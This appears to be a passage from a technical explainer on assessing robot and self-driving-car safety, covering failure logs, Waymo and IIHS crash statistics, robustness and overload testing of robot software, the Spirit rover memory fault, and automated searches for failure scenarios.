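A long record can still lack details that an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor either allows what the driving software proposes or intervenes, so it can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They compare an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one whose log records only that the monitor failed.

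The two assessors reach the same conclusion as long as the monitor doesn't fail. If it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor with the coarse log appears to need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. The assessor with the detailed log needs about 10 trillion more, a thousand times as many. This second figure depends on the assumption that even a good monitor makes each kind of error at some minimum rate. If the assessor can't justify that assumption, no number of correct decisions is enough to regain 95% confidence.

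A cautious assessor may suspect that a good monitor would practically never make one of the two errors, so seeing that error even once is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the log doesn't give the type of failure, the calculation lumps both errors together and misses this possibility. A conservative method doesn't fix this, because it is conservative only about the information it receives. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

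These are theoretical worst cases with illustrative numbers, for one component, and Salako and Muhammad do not translate them into crashes per mile. They are still a good reason to keep detailed logs. The restaurant robot's log should distinguish stopping when nobody is there from failing to stop for a guest. This can be difficult to record because when the robot brakes, nobody sees what would have happened if it hadn't, and analysts may have to reconstruct that in simulation.

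### What a large fleet can show

The safety target determines how many miles are needed, but a larger fleet can drive them in less time. This is the best answer to the infeasibility argument, and Kalra made it herself in a RAND commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). The 275 million miles that would take 100 cars more than 12 years would take 10,000 cars about six weeks. She wrote that regulators would need other ways of estimating safety, but that widespread deployment would be "the true test".

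Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now almost reached that distance. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver up to the end of March. By the end of June, according to Waymo, the total was 271.3 million. The company compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

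| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation, which allows for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treats the human rate as known. Chance does not plausibly explain the difference for these outcomes. Waymo's advantage varies by crash type. It had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

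The comparison with human drivers is a larger source of uncertainty. Human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of human injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar concern, because the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

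### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), using federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, which human drivers rarely report. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They included 736 incidents from several companies and judged 22% of them definitely or possibly reportable.

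Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 59–75%, allowing only for chance in Waymo's count. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reported 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and called the study some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers.

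The results varied more by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher, although the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers injury crashes over a longer period. Waymo also gives more weight to the busier areas where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area. The two results are therefore compatible, but the choice of benchmark probably matters considerably.

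This check was only partly independent, because Teoh and colleagues judged the crashes themselves but took the mileage from Waymo, since no national rule requires companies to report it. They could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, which publish little or no mileage. They also consider reading every crash description unsustainable as fleets grow. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that IIHS concluded the federal monitoring system is inadequate for a large-scale expansion.

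Both comparisons also combine many versions of the software. Waymo defends this by saying that smaller groups would provide less statistical power and that recent miles make up most of the total. Combining versions is reasonable for judging the service's overall effect on road safety, but it does not show that next month's version is safe. Waymo says it assesses each new release separately, before deployment, through its safety case.

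Crash totals also provide little information about causes. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a detached wheel, not a driving software error.

### Deaths remain unsettled

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The RAND calculation shows why. At the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If there had been none, the record would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed for 95% confidence. If there had been one, the upper limit would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the national average. (The comparison is rough, because the national figure includes freeways and all kinds of motor vehicle.)

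Waymo is still far from the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. It added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, reaching 8.8 billion would take more than 40 years, although a growing fleet would get there sooner.

Indirect evidence suggests that Waymo's cars prevent deaths. Serious injuries have fallen sharply, and many of the same errors cause both serious and fatal crashes. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they cover only crashes that human drivers caused, so they can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

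Waymo's cars therefore probably have a lower death rate than human drivers on the roads they use, but the mileage does not yet prove it. The cars' rate could also rise suddenly, because a faulty update could reach the whole fleet within days, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes one at a time. Even 271 million miles under earlier versions would provide little evidence about how likely such an update is.

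## What happens when a robot receives invalid data, or more data than it can process?

A sensor fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours may never appear in a test fleet's logs. Testers can produce the same fault in seconds by changing a number as it passes between the robot's programs. This shows them how the robot responds to the fault, though not how often the fault will happen. They can also study overload by sending the robot more data than its computer can process.

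### A dictionary of troublesome values

Engineers used robustness testing on ordinary software before they tried it on robots. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, describe Ballista, a tool they built at Carnegie Mellon University. They used it to test 233 functions of POSIX, a standard set of functions that programs call to use operating system services, such as opening a file.

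Ballista chooses test inputs for a function based only on the types of input it takes, regardless of what the function is for. For each type, the developers compiled a short dictionary of values that tend to cause trouble. For whole numbers, these include 0, −1, the largest number the computer can store, and the numbers just above and below powers of two. For files, they include an empty file, a deleted file and a file that is open only for reading. Together, the dictionaries had 190 values for 20 types. Ballista combines these values, calls the function once with each combination, and restores the computer to its earlier state before the next test.

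The dictionary also contains ordinary values, because one bad input can hide another. On several operating systems, the function that writes data to a file returned normally when told to write zero bytes from an invalid address. It crashed only when a test combined the invalid address with a sensible length.

Ballista checks only that a function doesn't crash or hang. Testers can therefore use it without a specification, but it can't detect a function that accepts an invalid input and continues without reporting an error. Even so, Kropp and colleagues found robustness problems in 42% to 63% of the functions, depending on which of ten mature commercial operating systems they tested. The project eventually covered 30 systems and found 57 functions for which a single invalid call could crash the whole operating system.

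*Mutation Testing* (2016), a blog post from the team that worked on Ballista, gives one reason other tests miss such problems. Robustness failures often come from missing code, such as a check for negative numbers that nobody wrote. Developers often measure how much of their code the tests run, but this measure can't show that code is missing.

A value can also be valid in one machine and invalid in another. Kropp and colleagues cite the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on flight 501. Its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4 that could not handle the new rocket's different flight conditions.

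### Changing messages in a running robot

A single function call is rarely enough to test a robot. The restaurant robot has to start up, load its map, find its position and receive a destination before testers can check its braking software. It also works in a loop in which the wheels turn, the sensors report the new position, and the software corrects the course. If testers replaced all the sensor messages with invented ones, the data would no longer reflect the robot's movements, and the robot would probably fail in ways that reveal little about its software.

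Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, adapted Ballista's method to these conditions. Their tool is called ASTAA, short for Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures. Like the ground-vehicle tool in Koopman's slides, it alters selected values in the messages between the robot's programs and lets the rest through unchanged. Each alteration follows a rule of this form:

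for all messages of type A on channel X between times t₁ and t₂, set field f to value v.

A rule for the restaurant robot might set the first distance in every laser scan to −1 between the 40th and 42nd second of a delivery. ASTAA picks the times at random and takes the values from a dictionary like Ballista's. The other messages are real, so the robot starts up normally and its control loop keeps running.

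Testers first read the robot's documentation and write down its message formats, start-up and shutdown procedures, and safety invariants. ASTAA then generates and runs the tests, while separate monitors check for crashes, hangs and broken invariants. ASTAA works with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of open-source software in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. It also works with CAN, a type of network common in vehicles.

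The same test can produce different results on different runs because sensor noise and message timing vary. ASTAA therefore logs every message, altered or not, so that developers can replay the exact run that failed. If the failure recurs on replay, delta debugging shortens the log by removing some of the messages, replaying the rest, and keeping the cut only if the robot still fails. A second algorithm finds which fields in the remaining messages are needed to cause the failure, including the bad value and any ordinary values that must accompany it, such as a gear setting.

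Testers can check some components without live interception. A route planner, for example, takes a map and a destination and returns a path without feedback from the wheels, so testers can run it alone and feed it an altered recording, which is faster and easier than intercepting live data. More than half of the bugs that ASTAA found came from tests of separate components.

The team also learned not to alter timestamps and version numbers. The software usually rejected messages with altered values in these fields at once, before the test could reach the code that runs after that first check.

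### How little it takes to make a robot fail

Over five years, Hutchison and colleagues tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, and unmanned vehicles for land, sea, and air. They analysed more than 150 bugs from only 11 projects because confidentiality agreements ruled out the others.

One bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of the bugs. Another 22% needed bad values in several fields of a single message. Only 8% needed repeated bad data. About 5% needed no bad data and were mostly configuration errors that the unusual tests happened to expose. Nearly a quarter of the reports contained too little detail to classify this way.

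Many bugs appeared only when the robot also received ordinary messages. This was true of 74 of the 133 bugs that the researchers could classify on this point. For 36 of the 74, the robot had to reach a particular state before receiving the bad value. For 14, it had to keep running afterward before anything went wrong, and 24 required both.

With a smoothing filter, one invalid reading can corrupt every later estimate. Suppose the restaurant robot estimates its speed by adding 90% of its previous estimate to 10% of the latest reading. If one reading is "not a number" (NaN), the special value that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero, the new estimate is also NaN. Every later estimate will be NaN too, even if the sensor recovers within a tenth of a second, because arithmetic with NaN gives NaN.

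Some bugs also required 10 to 14 fields to meet particular conditions, and ordinary messages already met most of them. If the testers had built messages from scratch, with an even chance of getting each field right, they would have met ten such conditions only about once in 1,000 attempts, so changing one value in a real message is far more efficient.

Hutchison and colleagues argue that these failures are likely to occur in real use, because the inputs that trigger them differ so little from normal ones. That seems too strong as a general rule, because an input may differ from a normal one in only one field and still contain a value that the sensor never produces.

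Simple checks would have prevented most of the bugs. Checking each value on its own, for example that a distance isn't negative, would have stopped 58. Checking that values agree with one another, for example that a map's stated size equals its width times its height, would have stopped 40 more. The remaining 14 needed some other remedy.

The study did not compare ASTAA with ordinary testing, so it can't show how many of these bugs unit tests or field trials would have found, or how much sooner ASTAA found them. Most of the systems were somewhere between laboratory validation and prototype demonstration, so finished products may have fewer such bugs. Still, serious robustness faults were common in the robots this team tested, and automated testing could find them.

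### Two ways past a speed limit

Two of these bugs affected the speed limit, one of the simplest safety rules a robot can have. One robot's software checked whether its current speed was above the limit. When the speed was NaN, the check came out false, as comparisons of size with NaN always do. The software therefore never registered that the robot was over the limit, and the robot kept accelerating.

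In another vehicle, the speed limit failed only in reverse. The software represented backward motion as a negative speed and didn't remove the minus sign before comparing it with the limit. The negative value was always below the limit, however fast the vehicle reversed.

The table applies three versions of the rule to the restaurant robot's limit of 0.8 metres per second. "Size" means the speed without any minus sign.

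| Reported speed (m/s) | Brake if speed is above 0.8 | Brake if size is above 0.8 | Brake unless size is at most 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| 1.2 | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| −1.2 (reversing) | Drives on | Brakes | Brakes |
| NaN | Drives on | Drives on | Brakes |

The second and third versions differ only for NaN, so a reviewer could easily consider them interchangeable. The third is safer because the robot keeps driving only if the check confirms that its speed is acceptable.

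Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, found that negative or NaN ("not a number") speed commands made several systems break their limits. They also found a fault in ArduPilot, an open-source drone platform, that valid data could trigger. The speed along each of two axes stayed within the limit, but the combined speed did not. If the restaurant robot moved at 0.7 metres per second along each axis, its combined speed would be √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 0.99 metres per second.

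Very large numbers can also make a robot's software hang. Robot software often converts an angle to the range between −180 and 180 degrees by repeatedly subtracting a full turn. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so if the angle is large enough, subtracting a full turn leaves it unchanged and the loop never ends. Hutchison and colleagues found this failure in one system they tested.

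### Failures without a crash

A robot can exceed its speed limit while its software keeps running, so a tester who looks only for crashes would miss the fault. About 69% of the bugs that Hutchison and colleagues analysed showed up as crashes or hangs, but several of the systems had no safety specification, so their monitors could usually check only for crashes and hangs. In one system that had a specification, 64% of the bugs were safety violations that crash detection would have missed.

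Zizyte and colleagues report a higher share for an unmanned ground vehicle, where 22 of 27 bugs were found only through invariant checks. The vehicle may be the same system at a different stage of testing, since they write that only one of the mature systems came with a concrete safety specification. The two figures may therefore not be independent evidence.

For four open-source robots, the testers had to work out the invariants from the online documentation, and 9 of the 34 bugs they found were invariant violations. Testers can find only violations of rules that someone has written down, so the smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that these robots were safer. In one violation, an invalid joystick message made a Niryo One arm hit its own body. In another, malformed commands bent the joints of a Fetch warehouse robot beyond their documented limits.

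Writing the invariants can take less effort than developers fear. Speed and joint limits are usually in the manual, and most robots already broadcast their speed and joint positions. But the monitor needs a reliable source, because if it reads the same altered speed as the robot, it may miss the same violation. In simulation, testers can use the simulator's own record of the robot's speed.

### Can the bad value get in from outside?

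Developers often respond to a robustness bug by saying that the input could never occur. Hutchison and colleagues reported that in one of the projects, a robot arm accepted negative angles of any size and could swing into its own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible. A few weeks later they accidentally triggered the bug on the real robot, and the arm badly damaged an expensive tool.

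Even so, developers can't fix everything at once, and some internal bugs are indeed impossible to reach from outside. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, describe a method called RIOT for telling which ones matter. It starts with a bug in a single component and works outwards in four steps:

1. Testers send exceptional values to the component alone until it fails. This is much faster than running the whole robot.
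2. Software shortens the failing log, identifies the relevant fields and varies their values to find a general rule for when the component fails.
3. The testers alter the robot's external inputs, such as its destination, and use statistics to see which of them affect the relevant internal fields. The system is too noisy for them to trace each effect directly.
4. An optimisation algorithm adjusts those external inputs to bring the internal values closer and closer to the failure rule. If it succeeds, the result is a recording that makes the complete robot fail.

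Katz and colleagues tested the Husky, a wheeled rover from Clearpath Robotics. They reduced a recording of several thousand messages to a single message that crashed the rover's navigation program. The program crashed when the product of two map coordinates was negative or very large. They also found that destinations in a strip near the lower edge of the map produced such coordinates.

These destinations were ordinary, valid positions, so no dictionary of exceptional values would include them. Katz and colleagues estimate that random testing would need about 60,000 attempts for a 90% chance of hitting the strip, even if the testers already knew which inputs to vary. That corresponds to about one hit per 26,000 attempts on average.

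However, the researchers had modified the Husky's software for this demonstration. The original code contains the faulty interface but doesn't use it, so nobody can trigger the bug from outside. The example shows that the method works, but it didn't reveal a danger in the robot as sold. A later developer could still make the same small change for good reasons, and the harmless bug could then become dangerous.

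If RIOT finds a route from an external input to a crash, the developers have strong grounds to fix the bug first. They should be more cautious about drawing conclusions if it finds none, because the search may have missed one.

A bug can remain unfixed even after people have known about it for years. In *Fuzz Testing in Behavior-Based Robotics*, Delgado, Campusano and Bergel sent random but correctly formatted data to the software of a Pepper, a humanoid robot that a Chilean university team had programmed for household tasks. They ran each of its 124 software states 100 times and found six errors. In one, the robot's speech recognition wrote "Yes" with a capital letter, but the next program accepted only "yes", so the robot treated consent as a failure.

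They then showed the errors to seven team members, each of whom judged three. In 17 of the 21 answers, the members said they had seen the problem before, and they rated all six errors as important for the team's competitions. The team had corrected one of them for a contest in 2018 but never added the correction to the main version of the software. The tests helped this team mainly by providing repeatable cases of problems it already knew about, which made those problems harder to ignore.

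### Valid data at the wrong time or place

A command can be dangerous even if every value in it is valid. The restaurant robot may extend its arm to clear a table or drive at full speed, but it shouldn't do both at once. In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues tested this kind of fault on the control software of Dala, an experimental planetary rover.

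They wrote a script for a normal mission, in which the rover drives to several places, takes photographs and communicates with an orbiter. They then created 300 faulty versions by deleting commands, inserting extra ones or swapping their order. Seven were so obviously wrong that the system rejected them from the start. They ran the other 293 in simulation, because a real rover might have behaved very dangerously, and checked 21 safety properties. One property was that certain activities must not begin until others have finished.

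The test oracle counted both needless refusals and missed dangers as errors, so software could not score well by rejecting every command. The established version behaved correctly in 74.1% of the runs. It could hardly have scored much higher, because it had no built-in protection for two of the four groups of properties. An early version of a new design scored 72.7%, partly because its developers had accidentally left out one of the protections. The tests revealed this omission, and a corrected version scored 95.9%.

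Only one of the 12 remaining bad runs was a real software failure. The other 11 were errors by the oracle, which monitored commands and replies from outside and, because of a delay, sometimes recorded two nearly simultaneous events in the wrong order. With these errors corrected, the score would be 99.7%. But the same delay could also make a dangerous run look correct, and Powell and colleagues had no way to notice such cases because nothing about them would look unusual.

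False data can also make a robot fail when it is plausible enough to pass a range check. In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos added errors to the satellite position data of a simulated military vehicle that was following another in a convoy. A search algorithm chose when each error began, how long it lasted and how large it was. Offsets as small as 1.1 metres, combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second, could make the mission fail. In some of the failures, the vehicle left its path or fell too far behind.

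To detect the error, the vehicle would have to compare the reported positions with another source, such as the distance its wheels had covered. After ten seconds, the drift alone would have added a metre to the difference between the two.

### When scans arrive faster than the robot can process them

Engineers use several tests to find out how a robot copes with heavy or prolonged work. Chur and colleagues take the definitions of load, volume and endurance tests from software standards. A recovery test can follow any of them.

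| Test | What the testers do | Example for the restaurant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Load test | Raise the workload from low to peak and find where performance breaks down | More guests and moving chairs for the robot to track |
| Volume test | Give the system very large amounts of data, or nearly fill its storage | A disk with months of old delivery logs |
| Endurance test | Run the system continuously for a long time | Two weeks of deliveries without a restart |
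| Recovery test | Remove the load or fault and check that normal operation returns | The dining room empties after the lunchtime rush |

Suppose the restaurant robot's laser produces 10 scans a second. In a crowded room, the software needs 120 milliseconds to process each one, so it completes only 8.33 a second. If it drops none, then after 30 seconds it has received 300 scans and processed 250, leaving 50 in a queue. A new scan must wait 50 × 0.12 = 6 seconds. In that time, a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second travels 4.8 metres. If a guest steps into its path less than 4.8 metres ahead, the robot would reach the guest before processing the first scan that shows them there.

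The delay keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts. If r is the number of scans arriving per second and s is the processing time for each, the wait after t seconds is

(r × s − 1) × t.

Here r × s is 1.2, so the wait grows by 0.2 seconds every second. If each scan took 100 milliseconds, the wait would not grow. A robot can therefore work correctly in a moderately full room and become dangerous when a few more guests arrive.

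The danger continues after they leave. If the processing time falls to 80 milliseconds per scan, the software can handle 12.5 scans a second while 10 arrive, so it needs another 20 seconds to clear the queue, and the robot still acts on old scans until then.

Checking the gaps between messages would miss this problem. Zizyte and colleagues suggest that if the documentation gives no timing limits, testers can look for gaps much longer than normal, such as three times the usual maximum. This check led them to possible infinite loops in one system. The overloaded restaurant robot would pass it, because the robot still produces a result every 120 milliseconds instead of every 100, far below a threshold of 300. Testers also need to measure response time, from when the laser takes a scan to when the wheels react to it.

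The usual remedy is to discard old scans. By default, ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, keeps only the last 10 messages in a queue. This would limit the wait in the example to about 1.2 seconds, in which the robot would travel nearly a metre. Keeping only the newest scan would limit the wait to 0.12 seconds at most. That works for laser scans because each new one replaces the last, but it would be a bad way to handle commands, since a later message might overwrite an order to stop.

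A robot can respond slowly even when its computer has spare processing capacity. By default, a ROS 2 program runs one task at a time and finishes it before starting the next. If the same program analyses camera images and handles stop commands, and one image takes 300 milliseconds to analyse, a stop command may wait that long.

Chur and colleagues found a gap in robotics research on load and volume testing, as well as on memory management. The gap in load and volume testing is partly due to how they classify studies. They count Wienke and Wrede's framework, which tests individual robot components under controlled loads, as performance testing. They also cite work by Maruyama and colleagues on the difficulty of predicting timing in ROS 2, and by Bédard and colleagues on tools for recording what its programs do. Endurance testing has received more attention, including field trials of an obstacle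 detection system over several weeks. In an overload test, testers must measure component speed and also check whether the whole robot stays safe while it is too slow and whether it recovers afterwards.

### An overload test for the restaurant robot

The testers must first decide how much delay is acceptable. Suppose the laser detects a person at 1.5 metres, the robot needs 0.4 metres to brake, and it must stop at least 0.3 metres away. That leaves 0.8 metres, which the robot covers in one second, so the total delay between scan and braking must not exceed one second. In the example above, the robot would exceed this limit in less than five seconds.

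A test could then proceed as follows:

1. Run a normal delivery and record the age of the data behind each movement, as well as processor use, memory and free storage. Use the robot's own computer, since a developer's faster machine would hide the problem.
2. Raise one kind of load in steps, for example to 50%, 100%, 125%, 150% and 200% of the expected peak. Start with scan data, then try camera images, map updates and network traffic, and finally combine them.
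3. Hold each step long enough for a queue to become visible. With an overload of 2%, the wait grows by only 0.02 seconds per second and takes 50 seconds to reach the limit. A ten-second test would miss it.
4. During each step, move a soft dummy into the robot's path at unpredictable times. Check that the robot stops in time, stays below 0.8 metres per second and obeys the emergency stop.
5. Remove the load suddenly. Measure how long the robot takes to return to its normal response time, and check that it does not carry out a burst of old commands.
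6. Repeat the test during start-up, while reversing and with nearly full storage.

To stay safe, the robot may put off map updates, ignore touchscreen input, slow down or stop. It should postpone or drop the least important work first, and that work should never delay braking.

Testers should also check for programs that failed and restarted unnoticed. Hutchison and colleagues recommend that a failing component report the error to the rest of the system instead of restarting silently. Otherwise a robot might appear to recover while its obstacle map is still empty.

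### A rover with too many files

A robot can fail because of data it has accumulated over time, as NASA's Spirit rover did after landing on Mars in January 2004. Its computer had 256 megabytes of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, and 128 megabytes of working memory, which a restart clears. By 21 January, the flash memory contained hundreds of files from the seven-month flight as well as new ones from Mars. The software that managed these files needed more working memory as their number grew, until none was left.

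The underlying fault was a design error in the file software, but two incorrect settings made it much worse. One let the file software take unlimited working memory. The other suspended any task that requested memory when none was available. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004) records that the rover could then not run any task that requested memory.

The computer restarted, but the files were in flash memory, which a restart does not erase. Each time the computer started, the file software read them in again and the memory ran out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*, this happened more than 130 times. The rover also could not shut down to sleep, so it ran low on power. In The Planetary Society's *Spirit is "In Recovery"*, the project manager Peter Theisinger said that the software was "not robust enough for the operations we were engaged in".

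Reeves and Neilson's *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* is a first-hand account from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where Reeves was the rover's flight software architect. It describes "several anxious days" without communication. According to Spaceflight Now's *Thousands of files deleted on Spirit to fix computer trouble*, engineers put the rover into a "cripple" mode that did not use the flash memory, and deleted files until it ran stably in its normal mode. They later erased and reformatted the flash memory, and Rayl (2004) reported that this had restored the rover to "like new" condition.

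A load test with a high rate of incoming data might not have revealed this fault, because the rover failed after accumulating too many files. A long test could also have missed it if the engineers had started with empty storage. They would have needed to combine volume and endurance testing by loading the computer with the files that months of operation leave behind, then operating it as on Mars. A recovery test would also have needed a restart with those files still in place.

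NASA drew seven recommendations from the failure, including testing the software's internal functions, checking assumptions about how it behaves, and sending data on the rover's resources back to Earth. The engineers might have had a warning from that data, since memory use can rise for weeks before a robot shows outward signs of trouble.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. A number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at or near the dark intersections, some of them in the way of other traffic, and the company suspended its service in the city.

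Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes, a car first sends a remote employee a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the power cut caused a spike in these requests. Employees fell behind, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

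This was the restaurant robot's queue on a larger scale, with people instead of a processor as the bottleneck. In an invented example, the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a power cut raises this to 90, then after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting and the next one will wait five minutes, even if no car has malfunctioned.

One car tested at one dark traffic light would almost certainly have passed, as the 7,000 crossings suggest. Even thousands of such tests on separate days would not have revealed the problem, because it arose only when many cars needed help at the same time. Ordinary driving is a misleading guide to this risk because cars then mostly request help independently, while a power cut affects them all at once.

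Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It also planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests but also removes some human checks, so the company needs evidence that the cars choose correctly without them.

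A load test for such a service would simulate hundreds of simultaneous requests and gradually reduce the number of staff available to answer them. It would also need an invariant for the waiting cars. Requiring them to stand still until someone answers prevents collisions with cross traffic, but it can leave a car blocking a fire engine. A better rule might require each car to clear the intersection and stop somewhere safe within a set time of making its request.

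## How do automated searches find the situations in which a robot fails?

A lot of software fails on the same few kinds of value, so testers can reuse one dictionary of zeros, negative numbers and NaNs on robot after robot. They have no such dictionary for situations. Suppose the restaurant robot's testers want to know when it comes too close to a guest, and they vary only where the guest sits, when the guest stands up, how fast the guest walks and how wide the aisle is. With 20 values for each, there are 160,000 combinations. At one minute per simulated delivery, a single computer would need 111 days to run them all. An automated search tries to reach the dangerous ones much sooner, by repeating four steps:

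1. Choose the parameters of a situation, such as the guest's seat and walking speed.
2. Simulate the delivery.
3. Score how close the robot came to breaking a requirement.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next situation.

### Scoring a near miss

Say the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, and let d(t) be its distance from the nearest person at time t. The score of a run is the smallest margin at any moment:

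score = minimum over t of (d(t) − 0.5).

If a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, each run can be scored as its closest distance to a person minus 0.5, so a negative score is a failure. Runs with closest distances of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.55 metres score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, while a run at 0.4 metres fails with a score of −0.1. An oracle that only reports pass or fail would record the first three runs as passes, so the search could not tell which came closest to failing. The scores show that the third run almost failed, so situations like it are worth trying next.

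*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of score "robustness". Software can calculate it for any requirement written in a suitable formal language. If the robot has to come within 0.3 metres of the table in the first 100 seconds, the score is 0.3 minus its smallest distance from the table, in metres, during that time. The score uses the smallest distance because the robot only has to get close enough once.

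To search for a breach of either the distance rule or the speed limit, testers can use the smaller of the two margins. But if they measure distance in millimetres and speed in metres per second, the margins might be 200 and 0.05. The speed margin would nearly always be smaller, so distance would rarely affect the search. Corso and colleagues suggest rescaling the measurements, which requires knowing their ranges, or scoring each one separately.

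The score also has to exclude situations for which nobody would blame the robot. If a guest walks up to the stationary robot and leans on it, the distance score is −0.5. Without this exclusion, a search would probably find this "failure" within minutes. The testers could score only the moments when the robot is moving, or penalise implausible behaviour by the guest.

### Any failure, or the most likely one

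The survey separates three aims. The first, falsification, is to find any situation in which the robot breaks the requirement. The second, most-likely-failure analysis, is to find the failure with the highest probability under a model of how likely each disturbance is. The third is to estimate how often the robot would fail overall.

Falsification alone can too easily find uninformative failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so it is weak evidence about the driving software. A search for probable failures would favour, say, a car that brakes slightly late at a junction. However, it needs realistic probabilities, which developers of a new robot may not have the data to estimate. Falsification is then more practical, although someone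 has to review the failures and discard the absurd ones.

### Choosing the next situation

The simplest method is random sampling, which ignores the scores. It can't get stuck, and it works well if failures are common. But if one situation in 100,000 leads to a failure, testers need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding one.

Optimisation algorithms use the scores to search for situations worse than the worst found so far, but they can get stuck in a local minimum. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.05, for a guest who stands up beside the kitchen door. If moving the guest slightly in any direction raises the score, a search that accepts only lower scores stops there, even if a guest behind a pillar across the room would cause a collision.

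Simulated annealing addresses this by sometimes accepting a less dangerous case. If the new score is higher by Δ, it accepts the case with probability e^(−βΔ). With β = 10, it accepts an increase of 0.1 about 37% of the time, but an increase of 0.5 only 0.7% of the time. Raising β during the search makes it explore widely at first and settle later. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of situations, combine the most dangerous ones and alter them at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores and uses it to predict which untested case would be most informative or dangerous. This suits slow simulations, but the usual models work poorly with many parameters.

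All these methods work poorly when the testers vary what happens at every moment of a run. If a simulated guest can do one of five things each second, a 20-second run has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to learn a rule for what the guest should do next, given where the guest and the robot are, so it doesn't have to search through whole sequences. That makes it better suited to long runs and to simulations with random elements. According to Corso and colleagues, however, it can need a great many runs, and the training is complex and sometimes unreliable.

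Optimisation and reinforcement learning can also return many failures that all come from the same fault. Once a search has found a collision that occurs when a guest is behind the pillar, it can find another by moving the guest a centimetre to the left.

Quality-diversity search, also called illumination search, looks for the worst case of each kind of situation. Testers first choose features that distinguish situations, such as the width of the aisle and the number of people moving, and divide each feature into ranges to make a grid. The search then takes a stored situation, alters it, simulates it and finds the cell where the new situation belongs. If that cell is empty, or the robot scores lower than it did in the situation stored there, the search stores the new situation in the cell. A 5-by-5 grid ends up with at most 25 situations, and engineers can quickly see, for instance, that the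 robot fails in narrow aisles but copes with crowds in wide ones.

The method depends heavily on the chosen features. If lighting causes the failures but isn't one of them, the results may all come from dark rooms without anyone noticing. A grid of six features with ten ranges each also has a million cells, so most would stay empty.

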